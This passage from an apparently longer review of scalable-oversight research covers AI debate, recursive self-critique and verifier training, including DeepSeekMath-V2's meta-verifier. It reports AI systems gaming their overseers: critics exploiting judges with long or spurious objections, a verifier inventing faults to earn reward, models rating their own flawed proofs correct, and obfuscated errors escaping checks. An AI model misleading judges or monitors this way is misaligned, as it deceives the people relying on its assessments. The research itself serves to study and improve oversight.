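Without a word limit, the critic came to write much longer messages and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long criticism. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but kept the critic from explaining subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless designers restrict them. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections.

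### Criticising a critique

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested chains of criticism without opposing sides, whereas in a debate each objection has someone who wants it to succeed. Two people answer a question independently. A critic compares the two answers and gives their own. At the next level, someone compares two such critiques, reading them together with the original answers, and gives another answer. Critics may reject both texts they compare, so nobody has to defend a position.

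In the first experiment, 32 graduates answered 64 multiple-choice questions on each of five kinds of exam. Wen and colleagues continued to a third level of critique for two of the exams. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | Answer | Critique | Critique of critiques | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 67.2 |
| Mathematics | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 93.8 |
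| Chinese reading | 71.6 | 78.7 | 84.4 | Not tested |
| Figure reasoning | 65.0 | 75.0 | 79.7 | Not tested |
| Civil service examination | 69.7 | 84.4 | 85.9 | Not tested |

Accuracy rose at every level, but so did the work behind each answer. A critique of critiques depends on two answers and two critiques, so it takes about five times as much work as a single answer. Wen and colleagues therefore compared it with a majority vote that took the same total work. In mathematics, a vote among first-level critiques reached 86.6%, four points below the critique of critiques. In English, the critique of critiques gained only 0.2 points over such a vote, and in Chinese reading it gained nothing. Much of the rise in the table could therefore come from pooling more opinions.

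The second experiment used AI-written answers and critiques on questions too hard for most of the participants. People answered 43.8% of the hard mathematics questions correctly alone. After reading two answers from the model Qwen2.5-72B, which was right 63.3% of the time, they reached 68.8%. With two of its critiques they reached 70.3%, but with two critiques of critiques they fell to 65.6%. Wen and colleagues tested two models on two subjects, and critiques of critiques lowered human accuracy in three of the four combinations.

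When AI models did all the work, adding levels of critique usually helped little. The useful test of a critic is whether it gives the right answer when one of its inputs is right and the other is wrong. In these cases, Qwen2.5-14B gave the right answer 55.5% of the time at the first level, 55.7% at the second and 52.3% at the third. When both inputs were wrong, it recovered the right answer less than 2% of the time. A defeater tree cannot correct errors if its critics choose between sound and unsound criticism little better than chance. Qwen2.5-14B is small by current standards, so the result is weak evidence of what stronger models could do.

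### Checking criticisms of a proof

Training models for mathematics now also includes critiques of critiques. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier model to list any faults in a proof and predict the score mathematicians had given it. The mathematicians scored each training proof 1 if it was complete, 0.5 if it had minor errors and 0 if it was fundamentally wrong.

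At first, the verifier's reward depended on the score but not on the faults. It could therefore give a flawed proof the right score, invent a reason for it and receive full marks. Shao and colleagues added a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the alleged faults existed and justified the score. Mathematicians had rated examples of the verifier's criticism to train it. The verifier's new reward was

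$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{meta}}$$

where $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the response has the required form, $R_{\text{score}}$ measures how close the predicted score is to the mathematicians' score, and $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the meta-verifier's rating of the criticism. Because the three terms multiply, a correct score supported by entirely invented faults can now earn nothing.

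The average quality of the verifier's criticism, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores remained as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier's rating was also part of the reward, so some of the increase may have come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier would accept.

Later in the project, the two models replaced human markers. The verifier examined each proof many times. Whenever it reported a fault, the meta-verifier checked the report several times, and the report was accepted if most of the checks confirmed it. A proof received the lowest score the verifier had given it if enough accepted reports gave that score, and full marks if no reported fault was confirmed. Shao and colleagues discarded unclear cases or sent them to mathematicians.

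This procedure is close to marking a defeater tree by hand. The proof is the root, the alleged faults are its defeaters, and the meta-verifier's rejections are defeaters of those faults. Unlike in debate, the writer of the proof cannot reply, and the models earn rewards for agreeing with expert ratings rather than for beating an opponent. The method needs experts who can recognise good criticism, at least at first.

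Repeated checking works only if each check has a reasonable chance of finding an error. In its most intensive search, the system accepted a proof after it passed 64 checks. If each check independently has a 5% chance of finding a given error, 64 checks will find it about 96% of the time. If the chance is 0.1%, they will find it only about 6% of the time, so an obfuscated error would probably survive. The search still produced complete solutions to five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

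A separate verifier was important because a model that wrote and assessed a proof in the same response tended to rate the proof correct, even when the verifier could easily find faults. Shao and colleagues later trained the proof-writing model to assess its own work honestly by rewarding it for reporting errors.

*ScalePRM* (2025), another method for training mathematical models, also has a model criticise a verification. The model is prompted to check whether the verifier missed errors in the steps it accepted, and whether its reasons for rejecting other steps were valid. The first check matters because reviewing only the reported faults cannot reveal those the verifier missed.

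### How often debaters ignore each other

In the physics debates of 2019, people evaded questions and repeated their own cases. None of the model experiments reports how often AI debaters do this. *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?* (2026) notes that most research on debate between models still evaluates the final answer, score or verdict, and much less examines the arguments.

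Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, state that their simple form of debate assumes both debaters will engage faithfully. Researchers have published figures on behaviour other than evasion, such as how often a judge checks a solution or how often a solver imitates the judge. To count evasion, they would have to record which of the opponent's claims each speech disputes and which it ignores.

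*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) describes an experiment in which two AI judges debated a verdict for up to three rounds of rebuttal. When the small model Qwen3-1.7B debated the much stronger GLM-5.1, accuracy rose by about 32 percentage points between the first round and the final verdict. But when the program could not read a verdict, it recorded "A" in the first round and kept the previous verdict in later rounds. Some of the apparent persuasion may therefore have been a correction of badly formatted answers. It is hard to tell how much, because the program did not save the full responses.

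### Untrained debaters and claims about equilibrium

Elasky and Carro prompted their debaters but did not train them to win. Such tests can show whether the arguments that current models write on request help a judge. They cannot test the equilibrium arguments for honesty, because no training has pushed the debaters toward tactics that would raise their scores.

Tests that prompt models without training them to debate can overstate or understate how well debate would work in training. A critic that is honest when prompted may start to bluff once training rewards it for winning. Elasky and colleagues point out that rebuttals that don't change verdicts in these tests might still be useful in training, for instance by giving the debaters more varied experience.

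Experiments that train the debaters come closer to the theory. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models to win debates about long texts, and judge models then answered more accurately. Training consultants to persuade a judge without an opponent did not improve accuracy. These results fit the prediction that competition makes persuasion more informative, although the debaters still argued for assigned answers.

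Kenton, Janzer and colleagues also looked for signs that training had settled. They matched solvers against critics from slightly different stages of the same run. Solvers improved for roughly the first 40% of training and critics for the first 25%. After that, neither improved consistently, and the two did not cycle through strategies. This does not establish an equilibrium, because a strategy that training never tried might have done better. A new tactic can change the results considerably, as the critic's quick success without a word limit shows.

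Only Guan and Hou trained models on a recursive protocol, a version of prover-estimator debate for QuALITY questions. They used Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and kept the debates shallow. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's behaviour barely changed during training. In a sample debate, the subclaims drifted away from the claims they should have supported. These results are better evidence that the models failed to learn the protocol than that they learned to exploit it. Guan and Hou also planned a baseline in which a challenger must pick one subclaim to attack, which is close to compulsory rebuttal, but they report no results for it.
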